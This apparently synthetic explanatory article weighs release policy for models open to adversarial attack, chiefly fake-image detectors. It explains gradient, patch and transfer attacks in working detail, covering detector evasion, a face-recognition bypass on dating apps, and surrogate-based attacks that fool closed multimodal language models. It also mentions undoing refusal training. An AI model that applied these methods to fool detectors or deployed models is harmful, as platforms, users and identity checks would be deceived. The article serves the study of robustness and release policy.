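# Release policy for trained models vulnerable to adversarial attack

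## Trained models, adversarial examples and degrees of access

A release policy for a trained model determines who may obtain the model and in what form. The developer can publish the whole model as a file, let people query it over the internet, describe it in a paper, or keep it private. The choice is hardest where somebody has a motive to fool the model, as with classifiers that flag synthetic photographs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built such a classifier in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* and published it with its code. It scores how likely a picture is to have come from an image generator.

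A few months later Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, tested the detector on the Twitter profile picture of Andrew Walz, a Rhode Island congressional candidate invented by a 17-year-old high-school student. Twitter had given the account its blue tick for verified candidates. The face came from a website that displays generated portraits, and the detector rated the picture 87% fake. After Carlini and Farid changed the pixels by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, the detector rated it 99% real.

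A release policy has to settle who should be able to download such a detector. Journalists and fact-checkers want it for pictures they cannot trace, social networks could run it on uploads, and other researchers want to test whether it works. Forgers want it too, because with a private copy they can adjust a fake until it passes as real before showing it to anyone.

### Training and weights

The detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, the developer feeds in an example with a known answer, measures how far the network's output is from that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over a large collection of examples.

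Wang and colleagues built their detector of generated images from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. They trained it further on 720,000 pictures, half real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. They blurred or recompressed some of the pictures to prepare the detector for similar changes to images online. It worked well on several generators absent from its training data. One version had an average precision, a ranking score where guessing gets 50 and a perfect ranking gets 100, of 99.6 on pictures from the generator StyleGAN, but only 70.5 on the output of a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs.

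Anyone who has a trained model's weights file and the network's code can run the model, take it apart or train it further without asking the developer. Someone with only the code must repeat the training to get a working detector. For this detector, that takes little compute. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt it from scratch and put a full training run at about 42 hours on one graphics card. Large models take more compute to train, and Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, note that a small number of organisations train the big models on which many applications rest.

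### Adversarial examples and robustness

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by when they happen. During training, an attacker may tamper with the data or with the model itself. Once the model is in use, the attacker changes its inputs. The altered picture of Walz is an attack of this second kind. It is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives the wrong output.

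The formal definition makes "changed a little" exact. Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label, and let d be the change, for a picture a list of amounts to add to each pixel. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y.

The symbol ‖d‖ stands for the size of the change and ε (epsilon) for the largest size allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition in this form without specifying how to measure size. For images, a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel. In one of their attacks, Carlini and Farid set that limit at 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Changing 1% of the pixels by that step was enough to get half of the fake pictures past the detector.

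The limit ε stands in for the requirement that a human still see the altered input as the same thing. It suits some fields badly. A virus writer can change a program as much as he likes, as long as it still does its damage. A forger does not have to stay within ε either. Carlini and Farid point out that the student did not need that particular face and could have used any other convincing portrait. Carlini and colleagues still defend the narrow definition, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

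Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on adversarial examples. One common formula for it is

E [ max L(f(x + d), y) ], with the maximum over all d such that ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, a number that grows with the model's error, and E is the average over inputs. The formula averages the loss under the worst permitted change to each input, so a robust model has a low value. A few hundred samples give a fair estimate of ordinary accuracy, but the maximum is harder to find because testers usually cannot search every permitted change. They instead run the best attacks they have and report the results. Any robustness figure obtained this way is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most proposed defences had soon turned out to rest on faulty or incomplete tests.

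Detectors of synthetic images have remained fragile since 2020. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of seven detectors, found that they were generally not robust against attackers who have the weights. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that later studies confirmed the 2020 result on more recent detectors. The *RAID* experiments included limits of 16/255 and 32/255, far looser than the single step that sufficed in 2020, so the newer detectors may be somewhat more robust even though they still fail.

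### Evasion and exploitation

Releasing a model can do harm in two ways, which call for different precautions. One is evasion, in which an attacker gets the model to miss or misclassify an input. This harms only people who rely on the model's output, such as a social network's users or a company whose virus scanner lets a malicious file through. Carlini and Farid add that a detector that has been fooled may be worse than none, because a fake profile gains credibility by passing it.

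In exploitation, the attacker uses the model itself as a tool, for example by undoing the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests, or by putting an image generator to abusive use. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) gives the example of DeepNude, a program that combined several advances in machine learning to turn photographs of clothed people into nude images without their consent. NIST describes a contest in generative systems between developers, who add protections against misuse, and attackers, who look for ways around them.

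The developer's options after release also differ. If attackers evade a detector, its operator can train a new one, which makes an attacker's copy of the old one at least somewhat less useful. But someone who holds a copy of a generator or language model can keep using it for harm, whatever the developer deploys next. The two dangers overlap for image generators of the type behind Walz's portrait, which learn by trying to fool a second network. A published detector can serve as that second network and help train a generator that makes better forgeries. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a researcher who trains a generator against every public detector until it defeats them all.

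### What each level of access allows

White-box access means having the model's weights and design. It lets an attacker calculate how the score responds to each pixel and change the pixels accordingly. The attack uses the same calculation as training, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of the training data, which this calculation does not need.

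Query access is the ability to submit inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its weights. The output may be a label alone or a label with a confidence score, which gives an attacker more information. Some attackers can neither see the weights nor query the model, so they build adversarial examples against a model of their own, hoping the target will make the same mistakes.

A developer has several choices between full publication and secrecy. Leibowicz and colleagues rank five levels of exposure for detectors. Gated download, in which approved users receive the weights, is a sixth level that fits between their first and second.

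| Level, from most to least exposed | What the holder can do | Whether the developer can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Published trained model | Anyone can run, study and alter the model in private and compute attacks on it | No; copies stay in circulation |
| Gated download of weights | Approved users can do all of the above | Only for future users; existing copies remain |
| Open queries | Anyone can test content against the model, almost without limit | Yes, by closing the service, though attackers keep what they have learned |
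| Published design without weights | Anyone with the data, skill and computing power can train a version of their own | Not the design; the developer's own weights stay private |
| Controlled service | Approved users can submit a restricted number of queries | Yes, user by user, unless someone has copied the model |
| Private use | Outsiders can do nothing directly, and may not know that the model exists | There is nothing to take back unless the model leaks |

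Release of the kind in the first row cannot be reversed, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) stresses. Gating can limit how many people hold the model, but not what each of them can do with it. Some gates are closer to registration than to vetting. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, users often need only agree to share their username and email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), though some developers ask for more information or for acceptance of particular terms. Even with careful vetting, the developer cannot know whether an intruder has got into the recipients' systems, a difficulty that Leibowicz and colleagues raise about giving outsiders a trained model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes gated from ungated download for a related reason, and counts only the ungated kind as what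 people generally mean by open source.

Open queries rank as more exposed than a published design because they let an attacker test fakes against the model they have to beat. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99.9% accuracy will be fooled, on average, after 1,000 slightly different versions of the same fake. This assumes that each version has an independent chance of getting through. The detector may catch all the near-copies of one video, which would lengthen the search, while an attacker who sees scores can use them to shorten it. An attacker with only the published design has to train their own version, which will fail on slightly different content from the original. Leibowicz and colleagues still expect a state intelligence service with large datasets to gain a great deal from the design.

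A developer who provides a model through a controlled service can monitor its use. In another invented scenario, a spy uses a reporter's stolen password to test a disinformation campaign against Google's detectors. Google notices the jump in traffic and locks the account. The spy has some answers by then but can't get more, so the harm is smaller than if the model file had leaked.

Keeping a detector private protects it from people who would tailor fakes to it, but does not reduce its ordinary errors. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, the highest accuracy any entry reached on videos from real users was only about 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of those videos had been made to evade a detector.

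The choices are similar for general-purpose systems such as language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists another level of access, at which customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the developer's servers without receiving the weights. These customers can change the model's behaviour, which plain query access does not allow.

### The dispute over release

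Those who favour publication argue that outsiders find faults developers miss. Hintersdorf and colleagues hold that a wide community can examine an open model, report its weaknesses and help repair them. They concede that public weights make attacks easier, but conclude that the benefits are greater for large language and image models. They offer this judgement at the end of a survey of attacks and do not measure the benefits against the risks.

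The synthetic-image detector shows more concretely what outsiders need. Frank and Holz worked from the paper and the released training data, and at first avoided the code. They confirmed the main findings, but also found that they had implemented one processing step differently because of its name, and that results on three test sets varied from run to run. None of this required the original weights. The weights matter more for attack tests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box attacks give the most accurate measure of a defence, and that they became the usual test because researchers published their models. Robustness against a weaker attacker is little evidence of robustness against a stronger one.

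The argument for restricting access to a detector is that access also helps forgers, so the more widely a developer shares the detector, the easier it becomes to evade. Security researchers have long answered this kind of argument with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows how it works, with only a small, replaceable secret such as a key kept hidden. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and ask that any such secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries.

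If a detector's secret weights leak, they are easy enough to replace, since training takes 42 hours. But replacement may not help much, because separately trained detectors share weaknesses. Carlini and Farid trained a cruder detector on different data, built fakes to fool it, and tried those fakes on the detector of Wang and colleagues without using its weights. That detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture, fell from 0.96 to 0.22, where guessing gives 0.5. With the weights, their strongest attack reduced it to 0.0005. Withholding the weights weakened the attack in this case, but the detector still did much worse than guessing.

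Leibowicz and colleagues answer that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity, and that delaying attackers is worthwhile even if determined ones eventually succeed. Carlini and Farid partly agree, writing that a detector experts can beat would still have made things harder for the student who invented Andrew Walz. They published their attacks in full mathematical detail but withheld the source code to make reuse a little harder.

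## What published weights give an attacker

The advantage of white-box access comes from being able to calculate changes to a picture instead of guessing them.

### The gradient attack

The attacker first chooses a loss, the number that the attack will try to raise or lower. A fake-image detector gives each picture a single score. If a high score means "fake", a forger can use the score as the loss and try to lower it, as Carlini and Farid did. Against a classifier with many classes, attackers usually use the model's error on the correct class as the loss and try to raise it.

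The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. This is a list with one number for each pixel value, showing how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker moves each pixel value a small distance α in the helpful direction and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit ε. For a forger who wants a lower score, the step is

d ← clip(d − α · sign(∇f(x + d)), −ε, ε).

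Here d is the change so far and ∇f is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, and clip enforces the limit.

The attacker repeats the step because a gradient is accurate only close to the current picture. After a small move, the network may respond differently to the same pixel. Researchers call the repeated version projected gradient descent, and it doesn't take long. *RAID* used 10 steps, having found that using 30 changed the outcome by less than five percentage points.

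A simple linear model shows how much the weights help an attacker. Suppose the score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.01. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker with the weights can raise the score by increasing every pixel with a positive weight and decreasing every pixel with a negative one. Each change of 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so the 10,000 changes together add 1.0.

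Someone who picks the direction of each pixel's change at random gets about half of them wrong, so most of the contributions cancel out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of pixels: 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. Knowing the weights therefore makes the effect 100 times larger, which is the square root of 10,000. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size in Carlini and Farid's tests, has about 150,000 values, so the factor could approach 390. It is smaller when a few large weights dominate, because most pixels then have little effect.

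A control experiment in *RAID* suggests the same is true of real networks, which are not linear. Random noise lowered the detectors' AUC, their score for ranking fakes above real pictures, by 10% to 16%. Calculated changes with the same maximum size lowered it by 65% to 87%, even though the researchers calculated them using the weights of other detectors.

### The 2020 attacks on a synthetic-image detector

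Carlini and Farid aimed most of their attacks at the detector of Wang and colleagues, using 10,000 fake pictures drawn at random from the images its developers had published. The detector's AUC on the published images was 0.97, and it stayed above 0.94 after blurring and recompression. The attacks tested whether a detector this robust to accidental damage could also withstand deliberate changes.

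Their first attack looked for the smallest change that would get a fake accepted. It minimised

‖d‖ + c · f(x + d),

where the constant c sets how much a lower score counts against a larger change. For each value of c the attack took 1,000 gradient steps, and a search then narrowed down the smallest c that worked. The resulting changes were so slight that saving the picture erased them, since an image file rounds every value to a whole brightness step. Carlini and Farid therefore restricted the attack to single whole steps and had it alter as few pixels as possible. Altering 2% of the pixels got 71.3% of the fakes past the detector, and altering 4% got 89.7% past. Nearly all of them passed with less than 11% of the pixels altered.

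For the other attacks, Carlini and Farid fixed the kind of change in advance and measured how much it lowered the AUC. They put the detector's normal AUC at 0.95 across generators, though it was between 0.96 and 0.99 on the pictures in these tests.

| Attack | Access to the detector | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One brightness step on up to 40% of pixels, calculated for each picture | Weights | 0.27 |
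| One brightness step on any pixel, calculated for each picture | Weights | 0.0005 |
| One visible patch, the same for every picture, covering about 1% of the area | Weights | 0.085 |
| One setting of the image generator, the same for every face | Weights | 0.17 |
| One brightness step, calculated on a substitute detector | None | 0.22 |

An AUC of 0.0005 means that when a fake picture is paired with a real one, the detector ranks the fake as more suspicious in only one of every 2,000 pairs. Every attack in the table left the detector worse than chance, so it usually rated altered fakes as more authentic than real photographs. The operator could not fix this by reversing the verdicts, because unaltered fakes would then pass.

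An attacker with the weights can also make a genuine photograph look fake, which could discredit it. This took more effort, because Carlini and Farid had to alter just under 7% of the pixels to get half of the real pictures misclassified, compared with 1% for fakes. They also attacked a second detector, which Joel Frank and other researchers had released. It recognised 99% of the pictures from one generator before the attack, but none after they changed half of the pixels by one brightness step.

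Fooling these detectors took changes roughly a tenth of the size needed to fool an ordinary image classifier. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled Wang and colleagues' detector, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the detector had learned a compression artefact from its training data. Outsiders could notice the pattern only because they had the weights, so the access that made the attack possible also gave the developers a clue about what to fix.

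The pixel attack was more effective with the weights than without them, which is the important comparison for release policy. The detector ranked one pair in 2,000 correctly against the attack with the weights, and 22 in 100 against the attack without them. The exact size of the benefit from withholding is uncertain, because Carlini and Farid tried only one substitute model. It was trained on pictures from the same generator as its target, which probably helped the attack. They considered the attack without the weights the more serious threat, because operators of important detectors can keep the details private and would still be exposed to it.

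Later researchers have been more open with their attacks than Carlini and Farid, who withheld their code. The *RAID* benchmark consists of 216,000 adversarial images that anyone can download. Its developers argue that attackers already had the methods and that defenders gain more from a ready-made test. Their decision does not conflict much with Carlini and Farid's, because by 2025 standard attack software was widely available and withholding another copy would have delayed few people.

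### Rehearsing in private

Attacks on a private copy of a published model are fast. Carlini and Farid needed less than 0.1 seconds to attack each picture, so 10,000 fakes would take under 17 minutes. The developer has no log of these attempts and cannot stop them by closing an account.

Without a private copy of the detector, the forger has to experiment on the live system. Carlini and Farid consider a forger who uploads one synthetic portrait after another to a site whose detector catches 90% of them. On average, the forger needs ten uploads to get one through. This takes little effort, but the nine failures give the site a chance to notice the account, and a forger who needs one particular picture to pass cannot use this method.

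Rehearsal is most useful for finding out why an attack fails. The first version of Carlini and Farid's attack beat the detector but stopped working once they saved the picture. They found and corrected the fault without showing any pictures to outsiders. Forgers can test in the same way whether a fake survives the compression and resizing that a social network applies to uploads. These steps do not reliably remove the attacker's changes. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, light compression or blurring after the attack helped the detectors slightly, but heavier processing hurt them more than it hurt the attack.

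Preparing a forgery in private matters more where content spreads quickly. Carlini and Farid point out that defenders have the advantage over months or years, because they eventually learn the forger's technique and can re-examine old pictures. But a tweet gets much of its attention within minutes. If the forger has made sure beforehand that the picture will pass the detector, the detector's operator may recognize the forgery only after most of the audience has seen it.

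### One pattern for many pictures

The attacks described so far require a separate calculation for each picture. An attacker with the weights can also look for a single change that works on many. Instead of lowering the score of one picture, the attack lowers the total score over a large collection:

minimise Σ f(x with patch d), summed over the pictures x in the collection.

Optimising a patch on many pictures prevents it from depending on the details of any one. Carlini and Farid optimised a 24-by-24-pixel patch on 5,000 pictures, then pasted it unchanged into the corner of 10,000 others. The model's AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.085.

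Carlini and Farid also attacked the detector through an image generator, StyleGAN, which builds a face from two sets of numbers, one for broad features such as pose and hair and one for fine detail such as freckles. They searched for a single setting of the fine detail that would lower the detector's score for any broad features. With this setting, StyleGAN could generate any number of different faces, most of which the detector classified as real. The faces looked as convincing as ordinary StyleGAN output and had no visible marks.

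Reusable adversarial patterns weaken the case for gated downloads. Computing a patch takes the weights and some skill, but anyone can paste it into a picture. If one approved user misuses the model, or an intruder copies it, the resulting pattern can spread to people who never had access. Once copies of a visible patch circulate, a platform can search uploads for it. The generator setting is harder to block because it leaves no fixed mark, though it only works for pictures from that generator.

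### Robust training and its cost

The main defence against these attacks is adversarial training. The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered pictures. The aim is a model that resists these attacks even when the attacker has the weights. Developers would then have much less reason to withhold them.

The linear model above shows why this is difficult. The largest possible shift in the score is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which in that case is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Shrinking all the weights in proportion does not help, because the normal difference in score between real and fake pictures shrinks as well. The model has to use fewer, stronger clues instead of many weak ones. The weak clues were useful on unaltered pictures, so accuracy on those pictures tends to fall.

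*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this trade-off for 186 robust image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The tests use three standard collections of labelled pictures: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of very small pictures, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs. The table compares the most robust model for each collection with the most accurate ordinary one.

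| Collection | Largest change to a pixel | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

This is real progress since 2020, when Carlini and Farid wrote that almost all proposed defences still left a classifier with 0% accuracy under small changes. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may not include later improvements. A stronger attack could also lower the figures. Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in model design. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the average loss in ordinary accuracy was 8.5 percentage points.

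The remaining weakness is more useful to an attacker who can choose among pictures. The most robust model's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 78.8% to 62.1% under attack, so someone with the weights can change its answer on about one in five of the pictures it normally gets right. A forger or spammer usually has many candidate pictures, needs only one to pass, and can use the weights to find out in advance which one will.

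Robust training also protects only against the kinds of changes that the developer trained for. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four robust ImageNet classifiers with 42.2% to 62.3% accuracy under attack at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 new pictures on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. On these pictures, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models can therefore still get pictures wrong that people can recognise when the attacker is free to make a new picture instead of slightly altering an old one. The pictures are deliberately odd, so the result does not predict errors on ordinary photographs. The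 search used only the classifiers' outputs, so withholding the weights would not have prevented it if the service returned scores.

### Synthetic-image detectors today

Detectors have not made comparable progress. *RAID* attacked seven of them with full access to their weights. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, AUC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. One of the five was Wang and colleagues' detector, which the researchers had retrained on pictures from newer generators until its AUC on unaltered pictures was 0.99. The retraining did not make it robust to the attack.

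These numbers may overstate what a forger could achieve. The researchers altered the real pictures as well as the fakes, which pushes the ranking further towards a complete reversal, but a forger normally controls only the fakes. Changes of 16/255 also distort a picture measurably, and the researchers do not claim that viewers would miss them.

Some detectors use no trained classifier and rely instead on the autoencoder inside many image generators, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds pictures from its own generator more accurately than photographs, so these detectors flag a picture as synthetic when the rebuilding error is small. An attacker can evade them by altering the fake so that the autoencoder rebuilds it badly. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested two such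 attacks against three detectors, using 300 fakes from three generators and 100 real pictures. Altering only the fakes, by 3/255 or 4/255, generally brought the AUC down to 0.5 or below. The more effective attack left more noticeable traces. One detector has an optional second score that improved as the changes grew, which suggests a possible defence. However, the researchers tried it on only 100 fakes, and it helped much less against the more effective attack.

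The developer of such a detector cannot protect it by withholding weights, because the relevant weights belong to the generator. Anyone can already download them for open models such as Stable Diffusion, so a forger who made the fake with one of these models already has the autoencoder needed for the attack. If the generator is proprietary, the forger may have to use another autoencoder, and the attack may be less effective.

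Robust training has made some ordinary image classifiers safer to publish, though it makes them less accurate and protects only against small changes. The evidence does not extend to synthetic-image detectors, because neither of these detector studies includes one hardened by adversarial training. Carlini and Farid doubted that such training alone would achieve much, since telling real pictures from synthetic ones is harder than recognising objects. A developer who publishes an ordinary detector should expect anyone with modest skill to be able to evade it.

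## How attacks reach models that were never published

Attackers can build an attack on one model and use it against another that its developer has kept private. Researchers call this a transfer attack, and they call the first model the surrogate. Carlini and Farid fooled a detector this way without using its weights. The attacker needs full access to the surrogate but none to the target, so one developer's published model can help attackers against systems that other developers run.

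### Why errors carry over from one model to another

The linear model used earlier to explain the value of the weights also shows why a surrogate can stand in for them. The target's score is again the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.01. The attacker cannot see these weights but has a surrogate of the same form, and moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the surrogate's score. Each pixel whose weight has the same sign in both models adds 0.0001 to the target's score, and each of the others subtracts 0.0001. If the signs agree for a share p of the pixels, the total effect is

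10,000 × 0.0001 × (2p − 1) = 2p − 1.

With full agreement, the effect is 1.0, the same as if the attacker had the target's weights. With 60% agreement, it is 0.2, still 20 times the typical effect of a random change. A surrogate therefore doesn't have to resemble the target closely, and the attacker can partly compensate for the difference by making a larger change.

Real models agree partly because their developers train them on similar data for the same task, so the same clues are available to each. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2021) mapped the parts of a video frame that most influenced different deepfake detectors. The maps highlighted similar areas, including the edges of the face, the eyes, the lips and the teeth.

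Many systems also contain the same published network. Training an image network from scratch is expensive, so developers often build on a public one, called a backbone. The synthetic-image detector that Carlini and Farid attacked began as a public ResNet-50. In models that answer questions about pictures, the backbone is an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers for a language model to process. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists two such models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, with the same version of CLIP, a public encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. BLIP-2 uses a related encoder, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have their own.

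If a system uses CLIP's image encoder unchanged as its first stage, anyone can download that stage. An attacker can then alter a picture of a dog until the encoder's output closely matches its output for a picture of a car. The later stages receive only that output, so they have little information for recognising the dog, even if their own weights are secret.

### Deepfake detectors

Neekhara and colleagues tested whether attacks transferred between four detectors from the three winning teams in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Each detector finds the face in a video frame, crops it and classifies it as real or fake. The researchers altered 100 fake and 100 real videos to reverse the classification, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. They counted only videos that the detector had classified correctly before the change. Attacks made using a detector's own weights fooled that detector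 every time. The table shows how often the same altered videos fooled the other three detectors.

| Surrogate | Basic attack | Attack designed to tolerate different preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B7 (Selim Seferbekov) | 38.5–59.5% | 62–89% |
| EfficientNet B7 (NTech Lab) | 49.5–94% | 72–99% |
| Xception (Team WM) | 12–13% | 33.5–49% |
| EfficientNet B3 (Team WM) | 15.5–22% | 35–47.5% |

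The basic attack often failed because the detectors crop and resize faces differently, which disturbs the attacker's changes before they reach the classifier. The second attack used changes that still worked after small shifts, resizing and added noise. It did better for every pair of detectors and raised the average success rate from 38% to 61%. The changes were nearly twice as large on average but still hard to see. Unknown preprocessing therefore gives a private detector some protection, but an attacker who expects it can remove much of that protection.

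Attacks transferred most often between the two detectors with the same network design, EfficientNet B7, succeeding 89% of the time in one direction and 99% in the other. These detectors came from different teams and used different software to find faces. Team WM's two detectors used the same face-finding software but different network designs, and attacks made against either one fooled the other less than half the time. Four detectors are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the classifier's design mattered more than the preprocessing.

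The researchers also built fixed patterns that, like Carlini and Farid's patch, could be reused. The same pattern could be applied to every frame of any video. These patterns fooled detectors other than the surrogate 20% to 94.5% of the time, but they were easier to see, with a perturbation limit of 40/255.

These results probably overstate the danger to a company with private training data. The four detectors were entries to one competition, whose organisers supplied the training videos. They also weren't very accurate, with an AUC of about 0.72 on the competition's test set.

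### Commercial face recognition

Commercial face recognition gives a more direct test, because outsiders know neither the model nor its training data. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's CompareFaces service in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*. The service scores how likely two pictures are to show the same person. They chose a target person and generated faces that looked like someone else, often of another gender, but that the service might still match to the target.

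The success of attacks that used only surrogate models depended heavily on which collection the target photographs came from. For targets from a standard collection of face photographs, the service accepted 48% of the generated male faces and 24% of the female ones at its default threshold of 0.8. For targets from FairFace, a collection balanced by demographic group, it accepted 0.01% of the male faces and none of the female ones. For a third collection, the rate ranged from 22% to 63%, depending on the gender or race of the generated face. At 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the rate never exceeded about 7%. An operator can reduce this risk by raising the threshold, but the system then rejects more genuine matches.

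The FairFace failures show that withholding a model can sometimes stop a transfer attack almost completely. But keeping the weights private gave little protection once the researchers also had the service's scores for 100 pictures. With those scores, their success rate on the same collection rose to between 91% and 94%.

The attack also worked on dating apps that Amazon does not run. The researchers used the service's scores to make false profile pictures from their own selfies, then registered the pictures on the apps. They passed real-time face verification on Bumble and Badoo, which are publicly known to use Amazon's face recognition, and partly worked on Tinder, whose supplier is unconfirmed. A weakness in a shared model can therefore affect many companies even if the developer has never published the model.

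### Driving models

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a car drives ahead of a self-driving car and influences its steering by displaying patterns on a rear-mounted screen. In a simulator, an attacker with access to the target model's weights brought the self-driving car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes.

The transfer test was much smaller. The researchers used one version of a driving model called TCP as the surrogate and two other versions as targets. All three had the same ResNet-34 backbone, but the targets differed from the surrogate in some later layers. The first target followed all four of the attacker's simulated routes to the end. The second, which the researchers had trained further on driving data, completed two routes and covered 89% and 79% of the other two.

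A manufacturer that adapts a public driving model should not assume that some extra training will remove the model's weaknesses. The evidence applies less to manufacturers that build their own models, because the surrogate and the targets were versions of the same system. The physical tests used a small robot car indoors, not a commercial vehicle.

### Public encoders against closed multimodal models

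The largest recent tests of transfer concern multimodal models, which take both pictures and text. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used five public models as surrogates, including three versions of CLIP. They altered 1,000 pictures so that a closed model would describe each one as if it were a different picture they had chosen. They limited the changes to 16/255 and did not query the closed models while building the pictures.

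A language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the closed model's description of the altered picture matched its description of the chosen one. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the descriptions have the same subject, and 0.8 that they are closely related. The table also gives results for M-Attack, a 2025 method that the researchers ran for comparison.

| Closed model | M-Attack, score above 0.5 | 2026 attack, score above 0.5 | 2026 attack, score above 0.8 |
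|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% | 30.7% |

The lower threshold is lenient, but chance agreement does not explain the results, because one of the weaker methods in the same comparison scored 0% on all six models. The stricter threshold better indicates what an attacker can expect when the details matter. Even at that threshold, between about one in six and one in two pictures succeeded against models whose weights the attacker had never seen. Each picture took under two minutes to make on one data-centre graphics card.

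GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 resisted the attacks better than their predecessors, but Claude 4.7 did slightly worse than Claude 4.6. The attacks also improved without any leak from the closed models. In a smaller test on 100 pairs of pictures, the full 2026 attack fooled GPT-5.4 69% of the time, compared with 36% when one component of the method was removed and the surrogates stayed the same. Even if a developer measures how well secrecy protects a model today, a better method may reduce that protection within a year.

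An attacker may need only one public encoder to fool a model that was never published. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports high average success across many models with CLIP as the only surrogate, though the attack worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-4o. Adversarial training and input image filters reduced the attack's success but did not stop it consistently, and these defenses could make the target model less accurate or slower.

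### Road signs on commercial cars

Tests on real cars have produced much weaker results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attack used printed signs and required no access to the car's model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

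The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and built each one on two public object detectors. They then drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered STOP signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Some of the cars recognise only one of the two signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. Over three trials of each combination, the attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two.

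Both successes involved the STOP sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested transfer between research models. Those earlier figures were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. The attack with the best reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the reported rates for the two that succeeded were 18.9% and 46.1%.

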